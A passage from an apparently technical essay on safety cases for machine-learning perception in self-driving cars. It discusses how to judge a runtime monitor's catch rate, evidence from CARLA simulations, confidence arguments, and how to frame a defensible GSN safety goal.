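Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a second favourable leg lowered confidence. The assessor started with 80% confidence in the claim. Tests alone raised this to 99.96% and the proof alone to 96.6%, but both together gave 96.7%. The assessor believes only about 1% of systems are free of faults. Faulty software can almost never be proved correct against a correct specification, but Littlewood and Wright assume that any software can be proved correct against an incorrect one. A successful proof is therefore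 about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong. After the tests, it raises the probability that the specification and oracle are both wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%, and good test results don't support the claim if the oracle is faulty.

Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts ever hold such beliefs, and some of the numbers look unrealistic. But a similar problem can easily arise with a monitor that never warns. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a monitor works in fog. They then drive for 100 hours in fog, where they expect the network to make errors, and the monitor stays silent throughout. If a working monitor has a 5% chance of staying silent for the whole test and a defective one has a 95% chance, the probability that the monitor works falls to 32%, so the silence is mostly evidence that the monitor is defective rather than that the network is reliable.

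### A monitor with its own sensor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured how a monitor's catch rate changes as the monitored network improves. They knew of no earlier study that had done this. In the CARLA simulator, a neural network drove a car through a town, while a monitor with its own lidar tracked objects ahead and braked if the car got too close. The monitor was conventional software without machine learning.

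The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios. They first let the network drive without the monitor, then replayed each trip with a monitor that could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The table compares the two safest versions, saved at the second and fifth stages.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
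|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The later network was safer on its own in all four kinds of traffic, yet with the monitor added, the car crashed more often than it had with the earlier network and the monitor. The later network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. Assuming that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes gives a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

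The same can happen in the example with 1% misses. If retraining halves the misses but removes only those that the monitor caught, the monitor's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, and silent failures stay at 0.4% of encounters. Silent failures increase only if the retrained network also makes new errors that the monitor doesn't catch.

Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car was very immature and crashed every few kilometres, and they followed only one training run. They designed the test so that the monitor's false alarms couldn't cause crashes. But they are right that a developer can't assume the effect is absent, so the developer has to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

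The monitor's own lidar did not make its failures independent of the network's. How much a second sensor helps depends on why the network fails. Lidar provides its own light, so it can detect a pedestrian when it is too dark for a camera. Thick fog scatters light for both sensors, so adding lidar should help less there. Bloomfield and Littlewood make a similar point about protection systems, where an engineer who chooses to measure temperature and pressure rather than temperature and flow rate has to know which combination suits the hazard.

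A monitor trained on different data can avoid some of the labelling errors and gaps in the network's training data. The closest evidence comes from Grewal and colleagues, who used an ensemble to predict another network's failures. But all of those networks learned to drive in the same simulator, so the ensemble's success doesn't show what different data would add. Testers could measure this by training two monitors of the same design, one on the perception network's data and one on other data, and comparing how many of the network's errors each catches.

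### Confidence in the argument itself

A measured catch rate supports the safety case only if the steps from measurement to claim are sound. In their 2019 work on confidence arguments, Burton and colleagues mark the points in a GSN diagram that need a separate justification, which they call assurance claim points. For test results, they ask for grounds to believe four things:

- The test data can reveal the faults that matter.
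- The data represent the conditions of use.
- The quantity measured is related to the performance claimed.
- The results extend to untested inputs, even where nobody knows what causes the errors.

A high AUROC on unfamiliar images, for example, fails the third condition if the claim concerns the network's errors.

Burton and colleagues showed with a pedestrian detector why the first condition matters. They chose ten of the network's internal feature maps that responded to the lower half of the body, then masked that half in 383 test images. Masking reduced the share of cases in which the maps were active from 80–85% to 5–25%. An overall pass rate would not have shown that the network depended on this part of the body. If a parked car hid a pedestrian's legs, for example, a monitor that scored the same features would lose them at the same moment as the network.

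Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, apply a similar check to OOD detection, examining confidence in the context, the evidence and the reasoning. For the context, developers have to show that OOD inputs occur in use and contribute to failures. For the evidence, they have to define OOD inputs precisely enough to test for them, and separate failures caused by these inputs from others. For the reasoning, they have to show that detecting such inputs is a relevant way to reduce errors. All three are difficult because OOD inputs are rare and the causes of a network's errors are often unclear. Burton and Herd suggest targeted experiments to measure how often OOD inputs cause errors, and simpler requirements, such as detecting every obstacle whether or not it is a person.

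Researchers disagree about whether to put a number on confidence. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, in *Confidence*, argue that a proper risk assessment needs one. Burton and Herd object that such calculations depend on inputs that are themselves uncertain and subjective. Both positions are reasonable. An assessor who can't defend a figure of 10% for doubt about the test images can still try values from 5% to 30% and check whether the decision would change.

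### Credit for an imperfect monitor

A monitor can make a vehicle safer even if it isn't independent of the network or very good, provided that its false alarms do little harm. For example, one that catches 60% of misses reduces unflagged misses from 1% of encounters to 0.4%.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) provides evidence from 54 driving scenarios simulated in CARLA, although its method corrects the perception output instead of raising a warning. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception, but with the perception network alone, 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. Adding the correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the other nine scenarios safe. In the remaining 12, the car's true situation lay outside the range that the method's error model allowed for, so its mathematical guarantee did not apply. The method is therefore useful even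 though its assumption sometimes fails, but a developer who relied on the guarantee without checking the assumption would wrongly count those 12 scenarios as safe.

The monitor should therefore stay, but the safety case should credit it only with the share of the network's errors that it has been shown to catch. Too much credit can make a vehicle less safe than it would be without a monitor. Burton and Herd describe how developers may relax the requirements on a network when they add redundant perception. If silent failures are limited to 0.1% of encounters, a network without a monitor can miss at most 0.1%. A developer who believes that the monitor catches 95% of misses may accept a network that misses 2%. If the monitor really catches 60%, silent failures occur in 0.8% of encounters, eight times the limit.

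The developer can count silent failures directly instead of multiplying two rates, which removes the need to assume anything about whether the network and the monitor fail independently. In a hypothetical test with 20,000 encounters, the network misses 200 objects and the monitor warns of 120 of them in time, a measured catch rate of 60%. The other 80 are silent failures, which occur in 0.4% of encounters. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.5%.

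### A goal that the evidence can carry

The invented test supports neither the original goal G1, that the monitor flags whatever the network cannot handle, nor the 99% in goal G2. It can support a narrower goal:

- **Goal G1:** In at most 0.5% of encounters, the network overlooks an object in the car's path and the monitor gives no warning in time for the car to stop.
- **Context C1:** Motorways, up to 100 km/h, light fog included.
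- **Context C2:** An encounter is one vehicle, person or obstacle at least half a metre wide in the car's path, counted once.
- **Context C3:** The goal applies to one version of the network and monitor, with the same camera and warning threshold as in the test. After any change, the developer repeats the test.
- **Assumption A1:** The mix of objects and conditions on the road matches the mix in the recorded drives.
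- **Assumption A2:** Reviewers found all the misses, using lidar and later frames but not the monitor's warnings.
- **Solution Sn1:** Results for 20,000 encounters drawn at random from recorded drives, with 80 silent failures and a threshold fixed before the test.
- **Solution Sn2:** The same results broken down by type of object, clothing, weather and light.

Sn2 is included because an average can hide a group that the system handles badly, as it did with SMIRK's construction worker. A1 and A2 each need their own justification, such as a comparison with traffic data for A1 and a second, independent review of some recordings for A2. False alarms are still covered by a separate goal with its own evidence.

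The new G1 includes no specific claim about unknown objects. Overturned trailers are so rare that the 20,000 encounters may not include any, and a monitor that never flagged one could still meet the goal. A limit of 0.5% also allows one silent failure in 200 encounters, which is far too many for a driverless car in traffic. The safety case would need further safeguards, such as radar or a lower speed limit, and the developer would have to test them on the encounters in which both the network and the monitor failed.
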